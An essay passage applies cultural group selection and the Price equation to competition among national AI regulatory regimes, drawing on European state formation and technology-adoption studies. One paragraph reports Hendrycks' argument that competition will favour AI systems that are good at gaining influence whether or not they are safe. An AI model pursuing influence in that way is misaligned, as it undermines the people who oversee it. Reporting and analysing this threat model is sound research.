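# Competition among national AI ecosystems as cultural group selection

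## What cultural group selection is and how it could act on national AI ecosystems

Cultural group selection is the spread of socially learned traits because groups that hold them do better than groups that do not. The traits can be customs, moral rules, forms of government or ways of organising work. The idea goes back to Charles Darwin, who argued in *The Descent of Man* that a tribe with many loyal, obedient and brave members would defeat most other tribes. The modern theory rests on a distinction that Darwin did not draw sharply, between what people inherit biologically and what they learn. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson developed the theory from the 1980s on, mainly to explain how people manage to cooperate in large societies of strangers. Researchers have since used it to study warfare, religion and competition between firms.

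States now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), and each writes its own rules for it. If the theory of cultural group selection holds for modern states, this competition could change which AI rules are common, even if no government intends it.

The United States must decide whether developers have to test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. In December 2026 no federal law required a risk evaluation before release, according to the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal for compulsory independent testing from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's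 MONITOR Act would go as far as requiring developers to get a license before releasing any advanced model.

Testing takes time and money, so a country that requires it might see its developers fall behind foreign rivals or move abroad. The country might also avoid an accident that would have set its industry back for years, and other governments might then adopt the same requirement. A requirement becomes more common among the countries that lead in AI when the countries that have it gain on their rivals, and rarer when they fall behind, however well it protects the public.

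### Groups, traits and the conditions for selection

In this theory, culture is information that people acquire from each other through teaching, imitation and other social learning, and that affects their behaviour. A norm is a standard of behaviour shared by a group's members, and breaking it draws disapproval or punishment. An institution, such as marriage or a licensing agency, is a set of norms, formal rules and roles that fit together and that people enforce. A group is any set of people with a recognisable boundary and its own norms or institutions. Most people belong to several groups, such as a firm, a profession and a nation, and selection can act on all of them at once.

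In the case of AI, the groups are countries. A national AI ecosystem is a country's AI developers, computing power, investors, researchers and users, together with the rules and agencies that govern them. The AI regime is the part of the ecosystem made up of the laws, agencies, informal norms and state strategy the country uses to govern AI. A testing requirement, for example, is part of the regime. The number of researchers in the country and the quality of its frontier models (models at or near the highest general capability of their time) are measures of how well the ecosystem is doing. The theory is about whether the success of ecosystems changes the mix of regimes across countries.

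That can happen only if groups differ in some trait, the differences last, the differences affect how well the groups do, and success spreads the trait. If every country required the same tests, there would be nothing to select. If countries dropped and restored their testing rules with every election, no rule would stay in force long enough for its effect on the industry to show. If AI firms rose and fell for reasons unconnected with testing, such as the price of electricity, rivalry would spread testing rules only when a country that succeeded for other reasons happened to have them. And if a country's rules benefited it without enlarging its industry, attracting foreigners, or impressing other governments, the rules would not spread.

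The theory concerns culture rather than genes because group selection requires lasting differences between groups. Migration soon wipes out most genetic differences between neighbouring groups, since newcomers bring their genes with them. Differences in learned behaviour last longer because newcomers tend to conform to the majority, they risk punishment if they refuse, and many practices benefit people only when their neighbours follow them too. For example, an engineer who moves from a country without a testing law to a country with one keeps her skills but must obey the law from her first day at work.

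Institutions are also hard to copy. A regulator's effectiveness depends largely on the habits and unwritten knowledge of its staff, and on how its rules fit with courts, procurement and professional training. A foreign government can copy the statute and still lack a working agency. It also cannot easily test the institution on a small scale, because many rules have no effect until most of the people concerned follow them. These obstacles preserve the differences between countries that selection requires, but they also slow the spread of good institutions.

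### Three routes from success to spread

Theorists distinguish three ways a group's success can make its traits more common. The oldest is differential survival and growth, in which some groups last or expand while others shrink or end. Defeat in war is the clearest example, although the losers often survive, join the winning society and adopt its customs. This process can be very slow. Anthropologists estimated from the rate at which small societies in Papua New Guinea disappeared that a trait that helped its group would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of the groups in a region.

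States seldom disappear today, even if, as the sociologist Charles Tilly argued, war weeded out the weaker kinds of state in the past. But an AI ecosystem can grow or shrink quickly, as measured by its share of the world's computing power, researchers or leading models. A country whose AI industry shrinks survives as a state, but its AI rules govern a shrinking share of the world's AI development, which under the theory counts as a decline in those rules.

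In selective migration, people, firms or capital move to groups that offer them more. The group they join gains members, and the group they leave may weaken or change its ways to keep the rest. An AI laboratory can open its next office abroad, an investor can fund a foreign start-up, and a researcher can emigrate. Such movement may not always favour light rules. In laboratory experiments, people readily left groups that could not punish free riders and joined groups that could. But those players stood to benefit from the rules they chose, whereas an AI developer pays to test its models and much of the protection goes to other people. The rules that migration favours therefore depend on who can move and what they want.

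In selective imitation, members of less successful groups copy the practices of more successful ones, without any need for conquest or migration. Boyd and Richerson found in a mathematical model that a practice can spread this way much faster than by the replacement of whole groups. Among states, legislators and officials who study foreign laws do the copying, but it is hard for them to know what to copy. A government that admires another country's AI industry sees its research grants, immigration rules, large home market and attitude to regulation all together, and may copy a part that did nothing for the industry or even harmed it.

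In the synthetic dye industry, an arrangement between state, university and industry first enlarged one country's industry at another's expense and then spread abroad by copying, over roughly a century. British firms were the first to make the dyes, in the nineteenth century. German firms then lobbied their provincial governments to support research chemists at the universities, hired the chemists' students and set up the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 German companies dominated the world market. After large research programmes had proved their worth in the Second World War, governments, universities and firms in Britain and America copied the German arrangements on a large scale. These arrangements supported research, so their spread is not evidence about rules that restrain an industry.

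All three routes tend to make groups more alike. Growing groups crowd out the others, migrants gather in the same places, and imitators come to resemble the groups they copy. Selection therefore weakens as it proceeds, unless new differences keep arising.

Proponents of the theory suggest that it may also apply to national regulation. Governments deliberately make firms compete through competition law, and they grant patents that reward inventors for a limited time before anyone can use the invention. Firms with better practices grow, and others copy them or hire away their staff. Proponents suggest that the national rules behind this competition may also compete, as governments and industries in different countries fare differently, learn from each other, and gain or lose people. For AI, this would mean that the national rules under which companies compete are also competing with each other.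 The proponents did not measure whether this happens.

### The Price equation

Competition between companies and competition between countries can favor opposite practices. Careful testing, for example, may put a company at a disadvantage but help a country where many companies do it. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, separates the two effects. It is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any population, including AI companies, but it can be more or less useful for studying them.

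Imagine that all the world's AI developers start at the same size, and that each either tests its models carefully or does not. Let $q_j$ be the share of all developers in country $j$, $p_j$ the share of that country's developers who are careful, and $p$ the share who are careful in the whole world. Let $w_{ij}$ be the growth factor of developer $i$ in country $j$, so that 1.1 means growth of 10% over the period. The average growth factor is $w_j$ in country $j$ and $\bar{w}$ in the world. A country that grows faster than average increases its share of the total:

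$$q_j' = q_j \, \frac{w_j}{\bar{w}}$$

where the prime marks the value one period later. The growth may come from expansion at home or from arrivals. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, a study of when people contribute to a common good, takes it to be selective migration towards groups with higher average payoffs.

The new world share of careful developers is the sum of $q_j' p_j'$ over all countries. Subtract the old share $p$, multiply by $\bar{w}$, then add and subtract the sum of $q_j w_j p_j$, and the change falls into two parts:

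$$\bar{w}\,\Delta p = \Big(\sum_j q_j w_j p_j - \bar{w}p\Big) + \sum_j q_j w_j \,(p_j' - p_j)$$

The bracket is the covariance, across countries, between a country's growth and its share of careful developers. In the last sum, $w_j(p_j' - p_j)$ equals the covariance inside country $j$ between a developer's growth and its being careful, provided that developers keep their habits during the period. That gives the two-level Price equation:

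$$\bar{w}\,\Delta p = \mathrm{Cov}(w_j, p_j) + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(w_{ij}, p_{ij})\big]$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is 1 for a careful developer and 0 for any other, and E is the average over countries, weighted by their size. The change in how common careful testing is worldwide is the sum of two terms. The first measures how much careful countries outgrow careless ones, and the second measures how much careful developers outgrow careless developers in their own country. If testing is costly to the firm, the second term is negative.

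A covariance equals a slope times a variance, so one can rewrite the right-hand side as $\beta_g V_g + \beta_w V_w$. The slope $\beta_g$ is the growth advantage of a country where everyone is careful over a country where nobody is. The slope $\beta_w$ is the growth advantage of a careful developer over a careless compatriot. $V_g$ is the variance between countries and $V_w$ the average variance within them. When $\beta_g$ is positive and $\beta_w$ is negative, careful testing spreads if

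$$\frac{\beta_g}{-\beta_w} > \frac{V_w}{V_g} = \frac{1 - F_{ST}}{F_{ST}}$$

The left side is the benefit to the group divided by the cost to the individual. On the right, $F_{ST}$ is the share of all variation that lies between groups. When it is near 0, each group is about as varied as the whole population, and when it is near 1, each group is almost uniform (Beheim and Bell, 2024, *Why cultural distance can promote*). The group benefit, $\beta_g$, is net of the cost. Suppose that each careful developer gives up $c$ in growth and thereby adds $b$ times its share of the country's developers to the growth of everyone there, itself included. Then $\beta_g$ is $b - c$, and the condition simplifies to $b/c > 1/F_{ST}$.

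### An example with three countries

Suppose that 90%, 50% and 10% of developers test carefully in three countries of equal size. The worldwide share of developers who test carefully is 50%, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance between countries is the average of 0.4², 0² and 0.4², or about 0.107. $F_{ST}$ is therefore 0.43, and the required ratio of group benefit to individual cost is 1.34. Careful testing can spread if its benefit to the country is about a third larger than its cost to the firm.

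If the countries are more alike, with 60%, 50% and 40% careful developers, the world share is still 50%, but the variance between countries drops to about 0.0067 and $F_{ST}$ to 0.027. The required ratio rises to 36.5. A practice that would have spread easily among the more varied countries now needs a much larger collective benefit to spread.

In the first case, suppose that over a single period a careful developer grows by 10 percentage points less than a careless one in the same country, and that a country of careful developers grows by 20 points more than a country of careless ones, perhaps because customers trust its products. The ratio is then 2, above the required 1.34. If the world total stays constant, the result is as follows.

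| | Country A | Country B | Country C | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developers at the start | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Growth factor of the country | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Careful developers after one period | 89.2% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 50.7% |

The share of careful developers falls in every country but rises worldwide, because the country that has most of them has grown. With the same growth advantages but the more similar countries, their worldwide share falls from 50% to 47.7%.

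Even in the favourable case, the gain lasts only if something renews or protects the differences between countries. Otherwise, careless developers eventually take over everywhere, because they outgrow careful ones within each country in every period.

Surveys of beliefs and norms give rough estimates of real-life $F_{ST}$. Across nations, religions, ethnic groups and political groups, these estimates generally exceed 0.01, and for some traits they exceed 0.6. A value of 0.01 would require a benefit 99 times the cost, while at 0.6 a benefit of two thirds of the cost is enough. By this measure, neighbouring groups differ about ten times as much culturally as genetically. The surveys covered attitudes to topics such as immigration and state control of the economy, so they don't establish where AI regimes fall in this range.

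The simple condition also assumes that a behaviour's costs and benefits do not depend on how many others share it. Beheim and Bell point out that in much of social life they do, and show that a higher $F_{ST}$ can then either help or hinder a trait that benefits the group. For example, a developer that tests carefully in a country where few others do may win the hospitals and banks that want a reliable supplier, but this advantage fades once all its neighbours test too. If countries differ sharply, careful developers mostly have careful neighbours, so few of them gain this advantage. A common format for reporting test results benefits from such clustering, because it is worth little until most developers use it. A high $F_{ST}$ therefore does not prove that rivalry between countries will favour cooperative behaviour.

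### When the trait is a law

In the example above, each developer decided for itself whether to test. If country A instead requires all its developers to test and enforces this, while B and C have no such law and no developer there tests, then all the variation lies between countries. $F_{ST}$ is 1, and the required ratio falls to zero. Inside country A, no careless developers remain who could outgrow the careful ones. Real enforcement is never complete, and some firms test without being required to, but a law that binds everyone removes most of the variation within the country and so gives careful developers protection that the voluntary practice lacked.

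When testing becomes compulsory, every developer in the country pays for it. The full cost then reduces the country's growth, while safer products, greater public trust or fewer accidents may add to it. The law helps the country succeed only if these gains outweigh the cost. A ban on a dangerous practice may do so if it costs little, while a slow approval procedure that catches few dangers may not. The contest inside the country also continues, because developers who dislike the law can lobby for its repeal.

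A further reason to treat a law as a trait of the country is that a testing regime consists of inspectors, laboratories, courts and companies with different roles, so no single developer can have the trait, even partly. Smaldino (2014) argues in *The cultural evolution of emergent group-level traits* that many of the most important properties of human groups exist only at the level of the group's organisation, and that selection on them differs in kind from selection on a group that merely contains many cooperative individuals. On this view, one should count countries, or the amount of AI activity under each kind of regime, rather than the share of careful developers.

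In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) extends the equation to organisations that contain AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals and make decisions with some autonomy. Harré splits the term for selection within groups into one part for the human members and one for the AI agents, and adds cross terms for cases in which the success of one kind is correlated with the performance of the other, as when a company promotes the managers whose AI agents do well. The model also includes selection among sets of rules. A set becomes more common when the performance it produces, minus the cost of monitoring and enforcing it, is above the average for all sets. Harré's groups are firms in a large population where any rule set can meet any other. States are few and very unequal in size, so the formulas do not transfer to them directly, though a testing agency's budget is an obvious counterpart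 to the cost of enforcement.

With countries as the units, the Price equation takes a simpler form. Let $L_j$ be 1 if country $j$ has the testing law and 0 if it does not, and let $L$ be the share of the world's AI activity under such a law. Then

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta L = \mathrm{Cov}(w_j, L_j) + \mathrm{E}\big[w_j\,\Delta L_j\big]$$

The covariance captures growth and migration, and is positive if countries with the law gain AI activity faster than the others. The last term captures every enactment and repeal of the law.

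The two terms can differ greatly in size. When there are only a few countries, one government's decision can have a larger effect than a decade of differences in growth. Suppose that only A, out of three equal countries, has the law, and that its AI sector grows 3% less each year than the sectors of B and C. The share of world activity under the law then falls from 33.3% to 32.7% in a year and to about 27% in ten. If B adopts the law in the first year, the share instead rises to about 66%.

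Whether the spread of a law counts as cultural group selection depends on why governments adopt it. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) uses the Price equation to argue that culture is a system of inheritance only as a metaphor or an idealisation. Nettle suggests that the apparent good design of many traditions may owe more to biases in how people take up and pass on ideas than to selection among the ideas. The point applies well to legislators, who can read, compare and redraft laws before enacting them. If B adopts A's testing law because A's AI industry is thriving, that is selective imitation, which is part of cultural group selection. If B adopts it because its own scientists recommend it, a trade agreement requires it or an accident has frightened its voters, the law spreads just as far but not through selection between groups.

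## The case that rivalry between states rewards capability over caution

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that the rules put a country at a disadvantage if its rivals do not adopt them. Testing and licensing take time, and on this view a country that delays loses wealth and military power to countries that do not. In the long run, cautious countries either become less important or give up their caution. If that is right, rivalry between states acts as cultural group selection on AI regimes and favours capability over caution.

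Sociologists and political scientists first developed this argument to explain how Europe's hundreds of kingdoms, bishoprics and city-states gave way to a few large states with standing armies and tax offices. AI rules have existed for only a few years, but the European record covers centuries of wars and border changes, enough to test whether competition selects among states at all.

### How war changed European states

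Charles Tilly wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war". Bellicist theory, which developed around this claim, holds that war and preparation for war produced the modern state and removed or changed its rivals.

*Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation*, an article on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, sets out the usual sequence of European state formation. After the Carolingian empire collapsed in 888, authority over its lands broke up among many lords. From about 1500, monarchs who wanted more territory fought increasingly expensive wars. They raised taxes to pay for the wars, and they needed fiscal offices and administrators to collect those taxes. Parliaments developed from the same need for money, since kings usually had to offer nobles and towns something in return for funds, such as a say in spending.

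War also changed how rulers governed their provinces. Medieval kings had poor roads and few officials, so they left the defence of distant regions to vassals, who could draw revenue from the people there. As roads and record-keeping improved, kings began to rule their subjects directly. The change was slow, and according to *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023), indirect rule still dominated even in France until the Revolution.

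More money and closer control let rulers raise larger armies. Broadstreet's *How War Made the State* adds that they conscripted their populations and built up the means to repress dissent. States with larger armies took land from states without them, which shrank or disappeared. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. Other writers put the starting figure as high as 500, depending on which small lordships they count.

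Success in war then made further success more likely. Sweden drew so much from the German lands it occupied in the Thirty Years' War that it hardly had to raise taxes at home. Armies improved their tactics and supply by fighting often, and victories gave rulers the prestige to demand more from their subjects. A state that lost provinces had fewer resources for the next war and was a more tempting target.

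Tilly's theory therefore claims both that war led states to impose taxes and appoint officials, and that it enlarged some states at the expense of others. For this to be cultural group selection, the states that gained land must have done so because of these new institutions.

### Elimination and emulation

Competition can change states without destroying many of them. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that some states that cannot defend themselves disappear, while the others emulate the most successful for fear of falling behind. No government stands above states to protect them, so each must protect itself, and states that face the same dangers come to resemble each other. Peter the Great, for example, remodelled the Russian army on Western lines after fighting the Swedes, and the new army helped Russia conquer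 Livonia and eastern Finland. In 1931 Stalin said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or go under.

This kind of emulation is selective and driven by threat, so it depends on how exposed a state feels. Waltz distinguished internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, from external balancing, in which it relies on allies. A state with a powerful ally can keep practices that would be dangerous if it stood alone. By the same reasoning, a country that buys its AI from an ally and relies on that ally's army for protection could regulate AI strictly at little risk to its security.

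Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, extended the argument to technology in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the idea that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Close studies of particular inventions tend to show engineers, customers and officials arguing over designs that could have turned out otherwise. Dafoe argued that such studies and the determinists could both be right because they look at different scales. People in one country have real choices over a few years, but over a century and across many countries, military and economic competition removes the technologies and institutions that leave a society poor or defenceless. He called this mechanism military-economic adaptationism.

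Competition can settle a broad outcome but leave the details open, as it did with railways. By 1900 every great power had them, and one without them would have moved troops and goods far more slowly than its rivals. But competition did not determine who built or owned the lines, or how the state supervised them. In Sweden the government built the main lines, while elsewhere private companies did much of the building.

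The most important condition Dafoe places on the theory is the scale of analysis. The mechanism also implies that competition must be strong, because competition provides the constraint. Dafoe treats military-economic adaptationism as a special case of a more general theory of selection, which leaves room for social choice where military and economic pressure is weak. *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe, examines how competitive pressure and technology affect the internal structure of states.

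Military-economic adaptationism firmly predicts that great powers will develop strong AI, but it predicts lax AI rules only where strict rules would weaken a country enough to affect the balance of power. If the leading country is a year ahead, a month of testing before each release gives rivals no advantage they can exploit, so domestic politics can determine whether the country requires it. If the country is only a month ahead, the same requirement could lose it the lead.

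### The argument applied to AI

The breadth of AI's uses strengthens the case. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to enabling technologies such as electricity and the combustion engine rather than to any one weapon. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) group it with the steam engine, electricity and the computer as a general-purpose technology, and suggest that such technologies have had deeper military effects than narrower inventions such as nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. States can restrict a single weapon without affecting the rest of the economy, but a general limit on AI could slow factories, laboratories and armies at once, which would put a state that adopted one at a disadvantage in both military and economic competition.

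The same breadth also gives a reason for patience. Countries gained from electricity by rewiring factories and training workers over decades, so a delay of a few months in building the first power stations would have mattered little. If AI is similar, a country's strength will depend mainly on how widely and well its people use it, and rules that make AI reliable could help. The case for haste is stronger if AI speeds up the development of better AI, because a small lead could then become a large one before a rival can respond.

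A government could prefer that everyone slow down. But before slowing down itself, it would need to know that its rivals were doing the same, and a rival can train a model in a data centre that outsiders cannot inspect. A government that expects its rivals to keep going has a reason to keep going too, even if it considers the pace dangerous. Game theorists have built models of such races.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, gave an early and explicitly evolutionary version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He reasoned that AI systems will vary, developers will base new ones on those that did well, and companies and armies will favour whichever systems give them an advantage. He argued that organisations that hesitate to give AI systems more autonomy will lose ground to those that do not, so the systems that spread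 will be good at gaining influence, whether or not they are safe. In this account selection acts mainly on AI systems and the organisations that use them, which leaves open whether it also acts on national rules.

American officials have applied this argument to AI regulation. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July under the title *Winning the Race*, said that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. An executive order in December 2025 sought to curb state AI laws on the ground that companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. A Pentagon strategy memorandum of January 2026 went further and ranked the danger of moving too slowly above the danger of imperfectly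 aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its operators intend.

Statements like these are evidence of the fear that drives emulation, but weaker evidence that rivalry caused the policies. A government that dislikes regulation for domestic reasons can cite a foreign rival to defend a decision it would have made anyway, and AI companies that want fewer rules also have reason to cite one. Testing whether competition itself changes states requires cases in which the competitive pressure varied and someone recorded what followed.

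### Borders and wars from 1490 to 1790

Cederman and colleagues tested the part of Tilly's theory that concerns territory. They combined the borders of European states, recorded every five years from 1490 to 1790, with a list of 346 wars between states. They attributed a gain to war if a state took the land from an opponent during or just after the war. They counted all other land gained from another state as peaceful. This rule treated land given up under threat as a peaceful gain, so it probably understated the effect of military power.

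For Europe as a whole, they measured how concentrated territory was by squaring each state's share of the total area and adding up the results:

$$C = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of places in state $i$, and $C$ is the chance that two places picked at random lie in the same state. $C$ rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790. States that spent at least a quarter of the period at war were also much larger than peaceful ones, and the gap widened over time.

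The histories of individual states were less uniform. Prussia grew mainly through war, as did Russia after the mid-sixteenth century. The Habsburgs gained much of their early territory by marriage and later took large areas from the Ottoman Empire by force. France gained slightly more land in peace than in war. Overall, larger states expanded more than smaller ones, and the difference was much greater in wartime. States that had already gained land through war tended to gain more, although this effect became too small to distinguish from zero when each state was compared only with itself at other times.

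The clearest results came from more than three million observations of pairs of states. When two states fought, the larger tended to take land from the smaller, while in peacetime such transfers were small. States that had gained from earlier wars gained more from later ones, even when comparing the same pair at war and at peace. States that had lost land in earlier wars lost more. In a further analysis, large states were more likely to start wars, and the states that started them usually gained territory.

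Yet Cederman and colleagues found little support for the idea that conquest steadily eliminated weak states. The number of states fell only from 263 to 215 in 300 years. War alone was only weakly associated with the end of a state, and large states were more likely than small ones to cease to exist.

In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), the political scientist Scott Abramson had already made that last finding central to a case against Tilly. Abramson compiled the border data that Cederman and colleagues later used, and his version begins in 1100. He counted a political unit as a state if no foreign power occupied it, it could levy taxes, and it did not share a ruler with another unit. The average area of a state more than doubled between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states accounted for the increase. The median state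 shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 300 in 1790. Small states also survived better. Among states that had lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. This pattern did not change when cannon, new fortifications and larger armies made war more expensive.

Abramson's explanation is that before mass conscription, money could buy armies. In the fifteenth century, Venice had 60% more revenue than France. Rich towns hired mercenary commanders for a season or formed defensive leagues. To test whether towns produced small states, Abramson used chance variations in climate that made some regions better for growing cereals, which could feed more townspeople. Where cities grew for this reason, political authority stayed fragmented. Large territorial states formed mostly outside the rich urban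 belt that ran from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Abramson describes the typical state, counting a tiny bishopric as much as France, while Cederman and colleagues weight states by area. Suppose one state holds 40% of a continent and 60 small states hold 1% each. If every small state splits in half, the median state becomes half as large, but the concentration index falls only from 0.166 to 0.163. Typical states can therefore shrink while most of the land belongs to a few great powers.

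The studies also treat the end of a state differently. Abramson counts every disappearance alike, including those caused by inheritance or a union of crowns. Cederman and colleagues separated war from peace and found that small states were far more likely to end in wartime and large ones in peacetime. War put small states at a disadvantage, but many large states ended for reasons that had little to do with war.

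Weighting by size suits the question about AI better, because a rule's worldwide effect depends on how much AI activity it covers. A few countries dominate the development of frontier models, much as a few great powers dominated European territory. But Abramson's results suggest that small countries could keep unusual rules for a long time, particularly if they are rich enough to buy computing power and models.

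Neither study establishes that war selected for particular institutions. Cederman and colleagues measured territory, and their results suggest that size and past conquests helped states grow regardless of their institutions. The Habsburg and Russian empires made the largest gains in the period, even though both were slow to introduce direct rule. In terms of the Price equation, countries grew at different rates, but the covariance between growth and the new institutions remains unproven. A large AI ecosystem could likewise outgrow its rivals because of its capital, home market and earlier success, whatever its rules.

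The theory is also limited in time and place. Territorial concentration in Europe has fallen since the early twentieth century, as conquest became rare and empires broke up. Cederman and colleagues cite scholars who attribute East Asia's first-millennium state system to emulation and learning rather than conquest. So even if war enlarged Europe's great powers, the process most likely to affect AI today is what Waltz called emulation.

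### Competition and the adoption of technology

If fear of rivals makes governments more willing to accept new technology, countries should adopt it faster when international competition is more intense. Milner and Solstad tested this in *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), using data on 20 technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008.

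They start from a political problem. New technology threatens established interests, which press the government to keep it out. Governments can do so with trade restrictions, monopolies or very strict safety standards. Milner and Solstad represent the government's choice as a level of support $s$, from 0 for blocking a technology to 1 for full support. Firms that the technology threatens offer political support for a low $s$, and consumers offer it for a high $s$. Later, with probability $p$, the country gets into a dispute with another state. The strength of that state is a random draw between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, so a large $\gamma$ means that states are very unequal. The government ends up choosing the $s$ that maximises

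$$3V(s;\tau) + g_f(s) + g_c(s), \qquad \tau = \frac{p}{\gamma}$$

The functions $g_f$ and $g_c$ are what firms and consumers gain or lose from the technology itself. $V$ is the country's expected result in international disputes, and it counts three times because a defeat hurts the government, the firms and the consumers. More technology improves $V$, especially when $\tau$ is high, that is, when disputes are likely or states are close in strength. A little more technology can decide a dispute between evenly matched states, but it changes little when one side is much stronger. Support for new technology therefore rises with international competition.

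Milner and Solstad measured competition by calculating how unevenly six resources were spread among states each year: total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. On this measure, competition is weaker when these resources are more concentrated. They compared it with annual growth in the use of each technology per person, controlling for war, civil war, form of government and adoption in nearby countries, among other factors.

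Technology adoption was faster when power was more dispersed. A fall in concentration of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise in the annual growth of technology use from 4.26% to 5.6%. This effect was larger than that of an equal-sized shift in form of government, war or civil war. Leaving out televisions and cash machines, which would be of little help in a conflict, increased the effect by about 20%. Changes in concentration also preceded and helped predict changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

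The study has more than 80,000 observations, but the main cause it examines, the global balance of power, has only one value per year and changes slowly. It has had few independent shifts since 1820, and many other things changed along with them. The results held when Milner and Solstad looked only at European countries, only at minor powers or only at the twentieth century, which makes a coincidence less likely but does not rule one out.

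Their Swedish example shows how the process can work inside a government. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament refused to fund railways. Large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke the peace in Europe in October 1853, and parliament soon approved large public investments, even though Sweden did not expect an immediate attack. Johan August Gripenstedt, the future finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15% of government revenue.

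Applying these results to AI rules requires care. Milner and Solstad measured how much people used a technology, and people can adopt a technology quickly under strict safety rules, as they did with air travel. In their model, a safety standard can only hold technology back. The model contains no accidents, so it cannot represent a standard that prevents a disaster or persuades hospitals to buy a product. They also did not find that competition sped up the invention of the 20 technologies, but the leading AI countries compete largely over new models.

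The domestic politics of AI also differs from that of railways. In Milner and Solstad's account, firms resist the new technology, and foreign competition gives the government a reason to overrule them. Today some of the world's largest and richest companies develop AI and want people to adopt their products. When both these companies' interests and rivalry between states favor a lenient rule, it is hard to tell which produced it.

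Under the theory, rivalry between two dominant powers could still leave room for restraint. A world in which the United States and China hold most AI capability is highly concentrated by this kind of measure. Milner and Solstad note that power was also concentrated during the Cold War, when the two superpowers worked together to limit the spread of nuclear technology. They add that their theory may apply less well to the most advanced technologies, such as chipmaking machines, because the states that have them can keep them from others.

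### Looser rules or stronger state control

The pressure that made European rulers seek power also led them to tax, count, conscript and supervise their subjects. This history of war and state-building points to a different conclusion from the one opponents of AI rules usually draw. Spruyt's *War, Trade, and State Formation* describes how modern governments, as they became better at raising revenue and mobilising people for growth and war, claimed to regulate social and political life far more intrusively than earlier ones had. If AI becomes as important to national power as armies once were, governments may want to direct the companies that build it.

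Rivalry could therefore produce two kinds of AI regime. In one, the government removes testing duties and licensing so private developers can move as fast as possible. In the other, the government decides who may train the largest models, inspects them, guards them against theft, and reserves some of the computing power for its own use. Sweden took the second approach with its railways. The threat from abroad sped up construction, and the state gave a naval officer what one account calls "authoritarian powers" to plan and build the main lines with defence in mind.

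Concern for national power has figured in American decisions both to regulate AI and to loosen regulation. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, citing American leadership in AI. Yet the Action Plan issued six months later called on the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and by December 2026 the three proposals for a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models were before Congress.

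A state can control AI tightly without being cautious. A government that takes charge of AI to win a contest will care most about dangers that weaken it against its rivals, such as stolen models, sabotage, or AI systems that its own commanders cannot control. It has less reason to care about privacy, discrimination or lost jobs, unless they cause unrest. It may also hide accidents that a private company would have to disclose. But the looser regime has no agency that can inspect models and halt their release. Where such an agency exists, it could also use those powers to protect the public, much as taxes that kings first raised for war later paid for schools and pensions.

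The effect of rivalry may depend on what each government wanted before the rivalry began. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* uses a formal model to argue that international competition speeds up centralisation only where rulers already have reasons to prefer direct rule. It also questions Tilly's claim that war made rulers extract more resources, arguing that leaders try to maximise their resources whatever the threat from abroad. On this account, rivalry would strengthen state control over AI in a country such as China, where the government already supervises technology companies closely, but might strengthen it much less in a country that prefers to rely on private firms. AI regimes would then diverge under the same pressure, whereas Waltz would expect them to converge.

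In *Bringing War Back In*, Schenoni argues that today's wars have contradictory effects on state-building because winners and losers both survive. States that lose ground in AI usually survive too. A government that falls behind might tighten control over its developers to catch up, or loosen its rules to attract new ones.

Tilly's account of bargaining suggests that it also matters whether the people who hold resources can leave. Rulers who depended on land and peasants could take much of what they needed by force, and they tended to build large coercive administrations. Those who depended on merchants and bankers had to negotiate, because money could move to another city. AI draws on both kinds of resource. A government can seize or switch off a data centre on its own soil, but it cannot so easily keep researchers and investors from leaving.

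## The case that mobile developers pull national rules down

Researchers, investors and companies that dislike a country's AI rules can leave. Locating an activity in a jurisdiction because its rules are lighter is called regulatory arbitrage. A government that wants to keep them may loosen its rules before anyone goes. If several governments loosen their rules in turn to keep or attract business, the result can be a race to the bottom, which leaves them all with rules they like less than a stricter common standard.

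Companies often make this argument themselves. The App Association, an American trade group, warned in *Antitrust at a Crossroads* that capital and talent would move to friendlier jurisdictions if the United States copied Europe's rules for large digital platforms.

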